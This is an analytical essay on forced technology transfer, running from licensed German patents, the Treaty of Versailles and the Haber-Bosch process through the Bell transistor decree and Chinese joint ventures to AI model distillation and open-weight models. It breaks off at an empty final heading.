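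In fields with licensed patents, German inventors applied for an average of 10.77 patents a year up to 1918 and 16.49 afterwards, an increase of 5.72. In fields without them, the average rose by 0.49, from 5.05 to 5.54. The difference between the increases is 5.23 patents a year. Foreigners also patented more in some of these fields, which suggests that part of the growth had other causes. After allowing for this, Baten and colleagues estimate the effect of licensing at 2.97 patents a year, or 28 per cent.

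Some of the extra patents may have had little value, since companies can use patents to obstruct competitors. German owners had to pay a fee that rose every year to keep a patent in force, and most gave up patents that were not worth the money. Among patents that owners renewed for at least five years, the increase was 17 per cent.

The size of the effect also changed between versions of the study. An earlier draft, summarised by the Hoover Institution, gave 38 per cent for fields with licensing. The published article, *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017), reports a 30 per cent increase for German firms whose inventions were licensed, much lower than the 91 per cent the working paper gave for such firms. The 28 per cent figure is a different measure because it covers whole fields.

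The most serious doubt is that patenting was already growing faster before 1918 in the fields that American firms later licensed, with the gap widening by about 0.2 patents a year. The working paper's tests for this give even larger effects, up to 49 per cent, but they assume that the faster growth stopped in 1918. If it had continued, it would have added about 3.2 patents a year to the later average, slightly more than the entire increase of 2.97. The calculation is rough, and the war may have distorted the earlier trend. But this result means the licences may not have caused the increase.

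The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the seizures did not cripple German research. German inventors soon returned to the American market. In the classes that Moser and Voena studied, they received 259 American patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. German companies had lost their old American patents, but they kept their laboratories and staff and could still patent new inventions. Baten and colleagues suggest that new competition pushed these companies to invent more, and find the largest increases in fields that previously had little competition. If so, the seizures intensified commercial competition.

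### Article 172 and the ammonia process

The Treaty of Versailles went further than the American law by demanding information that Germany had not published. Article 172, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), gave the German government three months to reveal the "nature and mode of manufacture" of the explosives, poisons and similar chemicals it had used or prepared for use in the war. Article 171 banned Germany from making poison gas, so the Allies were demanding the recipes for weapons that Germany was no longer allowed to make. The treaty did not require the Allies to destroy what they learned.

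The most valuable process was not one for making an explosive. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

High pressure favours the formation of ammonia. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia down, so the process needs a good catalyst to work at a moderate temperature. Carl Bosch of BASF turned Haber's method into an industrial process, and in 1913 the company opened a plant at Oppau, on the Rhine, that ran at about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Only 5 to 8 per cent of the gas became ammonia on each pass, so pumps had to recirculate the rest.

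German History Intersections' *Industrial Ammonia Synthesis according to the Haber-Bosch Process (1938)* explains that ammonia was mainly used to make fertiliser and nitric acid for explosives. The Allies had depended on nitrate shipped from Chile. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) describes how German submarines sank some nitrate ships in 1918, while other ships had to carry nitrate and finished explosives instead of food. A country with its own ammonia plants could feed itself and fight without these imports.

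Article 172 did less than its wording suggests. The *Treaty of Versailles* (1919) came into force on 10 January 1920, without the United States, which never joined it. By then a British commission had inspected Oppau and France had bought BASF's help. The Allies had access to the factory because they occupied the Rhineland. The treaty's terms probably put pressure on BASF, even though the deadline in Article 172 had not yet begun to run.

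### France pays for instructions

The treaty also let France use the German patents on the ammonia process. French missions went to BASF to learn how the process worked, but the company's managers and engineers passively resisted. According to Gannon, an inter-Allied commission supported the company's refusal to cooperate. The French chemists realised that they lacked the *tours de main*, the practical tricks that made the process work.

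While at Versailles with the German delegation, Bosch began secret talks with Louis Frossard, a French chemist. On 11 November 1919, Bosch signed an agreement with Georges Patart, the head of the French explosives service. France would pay 5 million francs, plus a royalty on each kilogram of nitrogen once its first plant was producing 30 tonnes a day. German chemists and engineers would help build the French plants. In return, BASF kept its factories and most of its other secrets.

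Patart later told the French Senate that the state already had the patents and had bought instructions for using them. Gannon is Patart's great-grandson and relies partly on family papers, so he may give Patart too much credit, but this explanation comes from the record of the 1924 Senate debate. It is also the clearest evidence that the treaty had failed to provide those instructions, since France had troops on the Rhine and held the patents but still found it worth paying the defeated company to explain them.

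Even then, France's plant at Toulouse did not produce ammonia until 1927, more than seven years after the agreement. *The French Nitrogen Industry during the Interwar Period* (Llopart, 2021) describes how private companies refused to take up the process, and in 1924 Parliament created a state company to run the plant. Some firms preferred the Frenchman Georges Claude's rival process, and others disliked competing with the state. The government also wanted the factory far from the German border. Politics and commercial rivalry account for much of the delay, so it is a poor measure of how hard the process was to learn.

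### Britain and the United States try without BASF

Britain had the documents but no such agreement with BASF. The British commission delivered a confidential report on Oppau and other German chemical works in February 1919. British officials also had a translated French report on the Oppau factory, which is listed in The National Archives' *Nitrogen and nitrogen derivative industry in Germany*. In April 1920 the government sold its unfinished nitrogen factory at Billingham to the chemical company Brunner, Mond, and promised it all the information the government had.

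Five years later a member of Parliament asked whether the sale had included this information. The minister replied, in Hansard (1925), that what the commission had learned was "practically valueless" and that nobody in Britain was using it. He cited Article 172 as the authority for obtaining it, although the report dated from almost a year before the treaty took effect. He had reason to play down the report's value, because he was defending the sale of public property to a single company at a secret price. Brunner, Mond did start making ammonia at Billingham at the end of 1924. It is unclear how much the report helped, but the company clearly still needed several years of work.

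The Americans had even less right to BASF's secrets, but they had more success than the British minister's remark suggests. According to *First Steps* (Travis, 2021), American officers visited Oppau in 1919 and took samples of the catalyst, probably in secret. A government laboratory in Washington analysed them and solved most of the remaining problems in just over five years. From 1924 it gave its results to any company that wanted them.

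The American laboratory's design produced three tons of ammonia a day. In 1922 Patart expected BASF's two plants to reach about 800 tonnes a day. The laboratory had learned how to make ammonia, but its small plants could not make fertiliser cheaply enough to sell. Firms instead used the ammonia for refrigeration and to make other chemicals. When Du Pont wanted to produce on a large scale, it bought rights to a process invented by the Italian chemist Luigi Casale.

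Casale's work suggests that the rest of the world would have learned to make ammonia in the 1920s even without forced disclosure. He had studied in Berlin before the war and knew about Haber's research, but he developed his own process, which ran at up to 850 times atmospheric pressure and was working by 1920. Claude's process used even higher pressure. Casale licensed his process widely and supplied the equipment with it, and his first customer was a Japanese company. Travis argues that BASF's reluctance to license its process encouraged such rivals. Forced access to Oppau may have saved France, Britain and the United States some time, but Italy had a working process before any of them had a plant.

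### Explosives, mergers and fear between the wars

By the late 1920s many more countries could make explosives without Chilean nitrate. The connection with forced disclosure is well documented in France, where parliament intended the Toulouse plant to supply the army with nitric acid in wartime and to sell cheap fertiliser in peacetime. The connection is weaker elsewhere, because many plants used Casale's process or another alternative.

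It is harder to show that disclosure calmed anyone. Gannon cites evidence that the French government decided at the end of 1919, soon after reaching its agreement with BASF, to continue research on chemical weapons and keep its existing stock usable for as long as possible. Lefebure, in *The Riddle of the Rhine*, warned of the danger that German chemistry still posed, and Marshal Foch, the former Allied commander, wrote a preface "sounding the alarm". The French could not learn from BASF's ammonia process how much explosive Germany might make in a future war, or whether it intended to fight one. Disclosure also did not reduce the capacity of BASF's plants, which the agreement had protected.

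The Allies also competed with one another for German business. In an exchange recorded in Hansard, a member of Parliament complained that French and American manufacturers had already inspected German chemical works and that the delay was handicapping British industry.

In 1925 BASF, Bayer and other leading German chemical companies merged to form IG Farben. Gannon argues that the treaty set French companies against each other and brought the German ones closer together. French companies did quarrel over which ammonia process to use. But some of the German companies had been cooperating since 1904, so the treaty cannot have started their consolidation, though it may have hastened it by giving them a common opponent in the negotiations. The German companies did well in those negotiations. For example, the treaty let the Allies claim a quarter of German dye and nitrogen production as reparations,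 but from 1920 to 1925 the Allies asked for an average of only 7 per cent.

German resentment is the most uncertain of these effects. Many Germans hated the treaty, but they had larger grievances than its disclosure clauses, including lost territory, reparations and the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. After the war, the German chemist Otto Poppenberg boasted that his country's chemical industry remained unbeaten. His boast suggests defiance, but it doesn't show that Article 172 caused it. Blaming the disclosure clauses for the next war would go much too far.

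### German experts after 1945

After the Second World War the Allies collected German know-how on a far larger scale. They occupied the whole country and could question anyone they found. The US Bureau of Mines' *Report On Investigations by Fuels and Lubricants Teams At The I.G. Farbenindustrie* (1946) explains that secrecy and five and a half years of war had hidden German work from outsiders. The teams were especially interested in how Germany made fuel from coal, a technology it had developed intensively because it had little oil.

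In August 1945 President Truman ordered the release of much of the information the American teams were collecting. The Commerce Department sold copies of their reports cheaply to anyone, and the Soviet trading company Amtorg was among the buyers. In 1946 Western governments agreed to open German-owned patents in their countries to one another's citizens without royalties.

Captured documents again left gaps. Earlier interviews had not given the oil industry enough information either, so two American investigators, Faragher and Horne, went to BASF's old works at Ludwigshafen and Oppau and questioned many of the staff again. The company could not bargain as Bosch had in 1919, but the investigators still needed its staff to explain what it had done.

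The historian Douglas O'Reagan reaches a similar conclusion in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), a study of how the Allies exploited German science and industry. He finds that written reports transferred less than officials had hoped, because much of the value lay in tacit knowledge. A company could learn from a report what German engineers had achieved and which approach to try, but to make the technology work, it often needed to hire those engineers or work with them for a long time.

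Governments therefore competed for German specialists. The United States eventually brought over about 1,600 under Operation Paperclip, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union, and some of them had wanted to go. France recruited Hermann Oestrich and a team of engineers from BMW, who designed the jet engine that later powered French Mirage fighters. On 22 October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists, who had no real choice, and sent them east with their families.

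The removal of German experts added to the rivalry between East and West, because an expert who worked for one side was unavailable to the other. Its effect on the arms race is less certain. German engineers helped the Soviet Union copy the German V-2 ballistic missile, and the Soviet version first flew in 1948. But Soviet managers kept most of the Germans out of the main Soviet design work and sent them home during the 1950s. A Soviet team under Sergei Korolev designed the much larger R-7, which launched Sputnik. The Germans probably helped the Soviet Union build its first missiles sooner, but the later ones depended mainly on Soviet engineers.

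The Soviet Union's transfer of centrifuge know-how from the defeated countries had longer consequences. Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who later wrote the 1960 centrifuge report, and he spent years helping a group of German scientists develop the machines. The Soviet authorities let him go in 1956 without his notes, but he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia and described it in his report. The Soviet Union thus lost its monopoly on know-how it had obtained by taking the people who could develop it.

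## Compulsory licences and forced technology transfer in peacetime

Governments also force companies to share technology in peacetime, when the owners can bargain, go to court or give up a market. In the 1950s an American antitrust case pushed the telephone company AT&T to license its patents and teach other firms how to make transistors. This sharing helped create a new industry and caused no quarrel between governments. China later pressed foreign companies to share technology in return for access to its market, and in 2018 the United States responded with tariffs.

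### Why Bell taught its competitors

Three physicists at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in December 1947. A transistor switches and amplifies electric current. Vacuum tubes already did this, but they were bulky and often burned out.

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T controlled. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from its factory arm, Western Electric, which had over 90 per cent of the American market. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three. While the case was pending, Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their power by charging high prices for the transistor. According to PBS (1999), Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, also thought that the best way to improve the device was to get other laboratories working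 on it. The early licences were only partly forced, since the lawsuit gave Bell a strong reason to share but no court had ordered it to.

The armed forces influenced what Bell taught. Bell showed them the transistor shortly before announcing it in 1948, and they chose not to classify it. They wanted to keep manufacturing methods away from the Soviet Union, but they also wanted several suppliers, so more companies had to learn those methods. McMahon (1990) recalls in *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that a nationwide transistor industry suited both the military and Bell.

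Bell held its first symposium in September 1951. SMECC's *1951 Transistor Symposium* reports that Kelly invited engineers to explore uses for the transistor, "particularly in military projects". About 300 people came. According to PBS, they learned what transistors were good for but not much about making them. The symposium therefore disclosed capability more than know-how.

The know-how cost $25,000, which Bell treated as an advance on royalties. In April 1952 licensees came for a second symposium, which lasted about nine days and included a tour of Western Electric's transistor factory in Pennsylvania. Estimates of attendance range from 20 to 40 companies. EEJournal prefers the figure in Bell's own history, 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. Bell then published what it had taught in two volumes that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". It also revealed a powerful method of purifying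 germanium, the material in early transistors, after keeping the method secret for almost two years.

### The 1956 consent decree

The lawsuit ended on 24 January 1956 in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge makes binding. The court had heard no testimony and decided no question of fact or law, according to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (D.N.J. 1981).

The decree, which Western Electric (1964) later reprinted for its managers, required Bell to license its patents to any applicant. Licences for patents issued before the decree were free, except to General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which already exchanged patents with Bell. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. If Bell and the applicant could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set it, and Bell had to prove that the royalty it requested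 was reasonable. If Bell needed an applicant's patents for telephone equipment, it could also require the applicant to license them to Bell for a reasonable royalty.

Under the decree, a foreign company could get a licence but had no right to Bell's know-how. Bell had to supply manufacturing drawings and specifications for equipment it made for its own telephone companies, but only to licensees "domiciled in the United States and not controlled by foreign interests". It could charge for the cost of gathering the information and a fair share of the development cost. Any government department could restrict these transfers on national security grounds.

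AT&T kept Western Electric largely because of the Defense Department. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952, during the Korean War, the department helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, later told the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In 1954 AT&T itself proposed compulsory licensing as a way to settle. Earlier that year its shares had risen by about 11 per cent relative to other large companies, apparently as news of a friendly settlement reached investors. In return for keeping Western Electric, AT&T had to stay out of almost every business except regulated telecommunications.

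### What other companies did with the patents

The decree freed 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the United States. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) find in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

They measured this by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. Their 2017 draft matches 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others that came out in the same year, covered the same class of technology and had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citations to the two groups rose and fell together until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, compared with 0.115 predicted from the matched patents, an increase of 17 per cent. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent,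 while larger and older companies increased theirs by about 6 per cent.

This is better evidence than the studies of confiscated German patents, because nobody picked Bell's patents for their promise. More than half had nothing to do with telephones, and the decree covered them only because Bell owned them. The companies that already had patent agreements with Bell serve as a check, since they gained nothing from the decree. Their citations to Bell's patents did not increase.

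The draft also finds that patenting grew by about a quarter more in narrow fields where Bell had patents than in similar fields where it had none. But this growth started in 1953, before the decree, so the decree cannot explain all of it.

Companies that made telephone equipment, which the lawsuit was meant to help, gained almost nothing. AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, and a free licence to make telephones was worth little without customers. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T broke up in 1984.

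Bell kept investing in research. Its laboratories employed about 6,000 people in 1950 and 12,000 in 1960, though they concentrated more on telecommunications. This is weak evidence of how an ordinary company would react, because regulators let AT&T recover its costs and earn a return through telephone charges.

In a separate study of the transistor, three members of the same team find that citations to 72 transistor patents rose by about 135 per cent after the 1952 symposium and licences (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). The 2017 draft used a wider set of patents and put the increase at 52 per cent. Both figures are uncertain because few inventions resemble the transistor closely enough for a fair comparison. Citations did not rise further when the licences became free in 1956, so the price seems to have mattered less than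 permission and teaching.

Companies that had attended a symposium increased their citations about sevenfold, while citations from everyone else doubled. About two-thirds of the extra citations still came from companies that had not attended, so many inventors could apparently work from the patents and Bell's books. American chemists, by contrast, had struggled to make German dyes from patents alone. But citing a patent is easier than running a factory, so the figures may understate how much manufacturers needed the teaching.

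Texas Instruments, then a little-known company, bought a licence, hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, and became a leading chip maker. Jack Kilby learned about transistors at the 1952 symposium and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that somebody would eventually have invented the integrated circuit without the licences, but they doubt that Kilby would have done so as early as he did.

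### Japan and the Soviet Union

Sony was a struggling young company when its co-founder Masaru Ibuka sought a licence in 1953. Japan's trade ministry hesitated to let it spend scarce dollars on the fee, and Sony got the licence only in 1954. The licence did not come with complete instructions, so Sony's engineers relied on Bell's books and on long letters from a colleague, Kazuo Iwama, who toured American factories and described the equipment he saw. By 1957 Sony had a pocket radio that would sell more than 1.5 million units.

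The Soviet Union did not need a licence, since American patents had no legal force there and anyone could read them. Alexander Krasilov and Susanna Madoyan built a working transistor near Moscow by 1949, before Bell held its first symposium. A Russian translation of a textbook by William Shockley, one of the inventors, appeared in 1953. Soviet physicists got the main ideas early from open publications, and the later licences probably added little to their understanding of the physics.

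From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through CoCom, a committee in Paris that restricted sales of advanced electronics and the machines for making them. In the 1960s Soviet officials obtained integrated circuits from Texas Instruments and ordered engineers to copy them exactly. A finished chip shows its circuit layout but not how pure the chemicals must be or how to keep dust out of the factory. By the early 1980s Soviet agents and front companies were smuggling in large amounts of chip-making equipment. The smuggling shows that the controls leaked, but it also suggests that Soviet industry could not make equally good equipment itself.

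Soviet chips stayed years behind American ones. Export controls were part of the reason, but it is hard to say how much they mattered, because Soviet factories also lacked the competition and large consumer market that drove improvement in the United States and Japan.

In 1976 a Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States was controlling the wrong things and should guard design and manufacturing know-how more closely than most finished products. The panel considered joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching among the most effective ways to transfer know-how, and Texas Instruments had itself learned from Bell in this way.

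### Market access in return for technology

China required foreign companies in several industries, including car manufacturing, to form joint ventures with Chinese partners. From 1994, a foreign carmaker could own no more than half of the joint venture. The partner was often a state-owned company that also made cars under its own brand, so the foreign company was helping to train a competitor.

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to require foreign investors to transfer technology in exchange for approval. Foreign companies complained that they were still pressured to do so, though less openly, by Chinese partners during negotiations and by officials who controlled permits.

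China also regulated licences under rules in force from 2002. A foreign licensor was liable if the technology it supplied infringed someone else's patent, and the Chinese licensee owned any improvements it made. A contract to supply technology to a joint venture normally lasted no more than ten years, after which the venture could keep using the technology. The United States complained of discrimination because two Chinese companies could negotiate different terms.

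The Office of the United States Trade Representative investigated these practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices, and reported on 22 March 2018. Its first finding, as listed in a White House memorandum, was that China used joint-venture requirements and other ownership restrictions "to require or pressure technology transfer". The other findings concerned the licensing rules, state-backed purchases of American companies, and computer intrusions to steal trade secrets. Washington now extends its complaint about trade-secret theft to the copying of AI models through distillation. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the office estimated the harm to the American economy at $50 billion a year or more.

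In a policy paper that September, the Chinese government replied that foreign companies had signed these contracts voluntarily and had profited from them. Many had profited; General Motors, for example, earned about $2 billion a year from its Chinese joint ventures in the mid-2010s. In a 2018 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, about a fifth of companies said they had felt pressure to transfer technology, and the share was roughly twice as high in aerospace and chemicals. Some companies may have underreported this pressure for fear of offending Chinese officials.

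A voluntary contract can still involve compulsion. In 1995 General Motors and Ford competed for a partnership with Shanghai's state-owned carmaker, and General Motors won partly by offering more technology, including a joint design centre. Either company could have refused to share technology, but it would probably have lost the deal to the other. Because the Chinese government controlled entry to the whole market, it could get better terms than a Chinese company bargaining alone.

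### Tariffs and the promises that followed

President Trump responded in part by ordering the trade office to consider higher tariffs on Chinese goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018). In July 2018 the United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on $34 billion of imports, and China retaliated the same day. Within two years American tariffs covered about two-thirds of imports from China. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs it examined broke trade rules.

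In March 2019, during the dispute, China repealed the licensing terms that Washington had challenged and passed a Foreign Investment Law, which took effect in January 2020. Article 22 of the law forbids officials to use administrative means to force technology transfer. The ban does not clearly cover a Chinese partner's demands or an official's unwritten hint that a permit may take a long time. China also phased out its limits on foreign ownership of carmakers, and Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai without a Chinese partner.

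In the trade agreement of January 2020, the United States and China promised not to require or pressure companies to transfer technology, including as a condition of market access or a permit. Most of the tariffs stayed in place. In 2024 the US trade office concluded that China had changed some of its practices but kept many others, and the United States raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. The threat of tariffs probably hastened the legal changes, but it did not settle the dispute.

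### How much the joint ventures taught

The best measurements come from the car industry. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) compared the strengths and weaknesses of individual models. Suppose one foreign carmaker is known for its engines and another for its brakes. If joint ventures spread knowledge, the first company's Chinese partner should become relatively good at engines and the second's at brakes. Comparing different qualities of the same car helps separate this effect from a general improvement in Chinese cars.

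Chinese carmakers did come to resemble their foreign partners in this way, and the study finds that shared suppliers and workers who changed employers helped to spread the knowledge. But the ownership link accounted for only 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own models from 2001 to 2014, relative to models from Chinese companies with no such link. An earlier version, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), estimated that the Chinese partners sold 0.9 to 3.9 per cent more between 2007 and 2014 under the policy than they would have if foreign companies could have invested freely.

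These estimates measure only the advantage of being a partner. If a supplier learned from Volkswagen and then sold better parts to every Chinese carmaker, the 8.3 per cent would not include that benefit. But China might have gained much of the knowledge that spread this way without the joint-venture rule, because foreign factories would still have trained workers and suppliers.

Other industries may have gained more. In 2004 China's railway ministry required foreign bidders for high-speed trains to work with Chinese manufacturers and transfer technology. Chinese companies were soon offering their own trains abroad, and Japan's Kawasaki complained that they were using its designs in ways its contract did not allow. Forced transfer is a weaker explanation for China's success in electric cars, since the country's largest maker, BYD, did not grow out of one of the big joint ventures with foreign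 carmakers.

### Whether rivalry explains the retaliation

The two cases suggest that compulsion spreads benefits when it happens within one country's legal system but leads to retaliation when it happens between rivals. AT&T faced its own government and could defend itself in court. It lost royalties but kept its monopoly, and other Americans gained most of what it gave up. American companies in China faced a foreign government that favoured their competitors. They received profits in exchange for their technology, but the US government also saw a strategic rival becoming stronger.

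The American licences were more widely useful because any applicant could have one, whereas a Chinese joint venture mainly helped the chosen partner. How broadly each rule applied doesn't explain the difference. The Bell decree covered one company, although a decree of the same year required IBM to license its patents too. According to the Justice Department, IBM's existing patents on punched cards and the machines that processed them became free, while it could charge a reasonable royalty for others. China's joint-venture rule covered every foreign carmaker but no Chinese one.

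The first half of the rule is too simple, because the decree failed in telecommunications even though AT&T obeyed it. The second half doesn't fit the timing. American companies accepted Chinese joint ventures for decades before the tariffs, and Washington supported China's entry into the WTO during that time. The tariffs also can't be treated as a response to forced transfer alone, since the Section 301 case included theft by hacking and President Trump wanted to reduce the trade deficit.

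Japan is the strongest example of a country forcing foreign companies to share technology without provoking retaliation. In 1960 its trade ministry let IBM manufacture there only after IBM agreed to license its patents to Japanese companies. Texas Instruments asked in 1964 to open a wholly owned factory. The ministry held out until 1968, when the company accepted a joint venture with Sony and agreed to license its integrated-circuit patents. The United States needed Japan as an ally and did not impose tariffs in response. In 1987, when Japanese chip makers had become powerful competitors, the United States imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, accusing Japan of breaking an agreement on chip prices and access to the Japanese market.

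Friendly countries can also face retaliation. In January 2007 Thailand, an American ally, issued a compulsory licence for Kaletra, an HIV drug made by the American company Abbott. WTO rules allow such licences. Abbott responded by withdrawing applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand, and the US government placed the country on its list of the worst offenders on intellectual property. Thailand was not a strategic rival, but its decision benefited Thai patients at a foreign company's expense.

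Retaliation thus seems to depend on whether the owner's government sees a national loss and thinks a response is worthwhile. A strategic rivalry makes both more likely. When the US government made AT&T license its patents, AT&T's loss benefited other American companies, including military suppliers, so the government had nothing to retaliate against.

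## How frontier AI know-how reaches rivals

American officials now accuse Chinese companies of taking know-how from American AI developers without a joint venture or any other agreement. The dispute also matters to other countries, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A skill that an American company wanted to sell only to its own customers can be available worldwide within months.

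### What an AI developer keeps secret

A frontier model consists mainly of *weights*, billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send it questions over the internet while the weights stay on computers the company controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, change them and run them without asking the developer.

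A model's weights can be copied exactly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they would fit on a portable drive. Running the model takes much more hardware, since the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. But a recipient who can rent the chips gets a finished product, whereas the buyer of a reactor still needed fuel, and a chemist with a German patent still had to find out why the indigo came out green.

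Training methods spread through papers and conversation, and sometimes a rival needs only to see that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but hid most of the reasoning and revealed little about the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way, along with a paper explaining how to train such a model. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the idea, but OpenAI had shown that it worked.

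A rival can copy training data like any other file, though a developer first has to collect it, clean it and often pay for it. Engineering skill is harder to transfer. Teams learn by practice how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and which of many small failures matter, so a rival must hire people from these teams or make the same mistakes itself.

Chips cannot be copied the way a model's weights can. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. These chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to the enrichment plants of the 1950s. A country that has a model's weights but lacks chips and experienced engineers can use and adapt the model, but would struggle to train a better one.

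### Open-weight models and the size of the gap

American and Chinese developers learn from each other's published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public 2017 paper. American companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and training method of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often publish detailed papers along with their models' weights.

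Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to eight months. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap as the time since the best closed models reached the best open model's current score. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the gap at four months for the first months of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

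The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives CAISI's eight, though this may be a coincidence. The analysis also mentions a bias in the other direction, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them at full quality.

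How Kimi K3 compares with frontier models depends on the task. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded from this that the United States had lost its lead. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

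The gap also seems to grow with the length of the task. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a British test in which a model must link many steps into a complete hacking operation. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as an Anthropic model released nearly seven months earlier, a larger gap than on narrow cyber tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the British institute produced the results. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model for cyber work in October and trailed closed models by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released.

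Even eight months is short compared with earlier technologies. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the project. A published model is also available to everyone at once, including groups that could never have trained it.

### Distillation and the September accusations

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a closed model's skills without having its weights. Developers collect answers or worked examples from a strong "teacher" model, then train a smaller "student" on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made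 by Alibaba. They could reuse the answers without querying OpenAI's models again.

Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. It cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model's developer still needs chips.

American companies and officials had been complaining about Chinese distillation since DeepSeek released R1. The most detailed accusation came in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the words and parts of words that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought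 the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies are well placed to know that the extraction happened, but their account leaves its importance uncertain. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which a few billion would be a tiny share. But a small number of excellent examples can matter a great deal late in training, so the quantity is weak evidence of how much the extraction helped.

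Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3 but not for the original R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June 2026, about a month before Moonshot announced K3, so the data probably affected only the last stage of training.

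China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, telling reporters that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

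Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, an American cybersecurity expert who calls the practice theft, also describes it as "part of the reason" in a passage quoted by Just Security.

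The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because copying alone does not easily explain how Kimi K3 outscored its supposed teacher at front-end coding. A better test would be what happens when American companies close off access. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios predicted that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by late November Chinese models were at risk of slipping up to nine months behind. But Chinese developers also faced tighter chip controls, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it.

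### Who has to share

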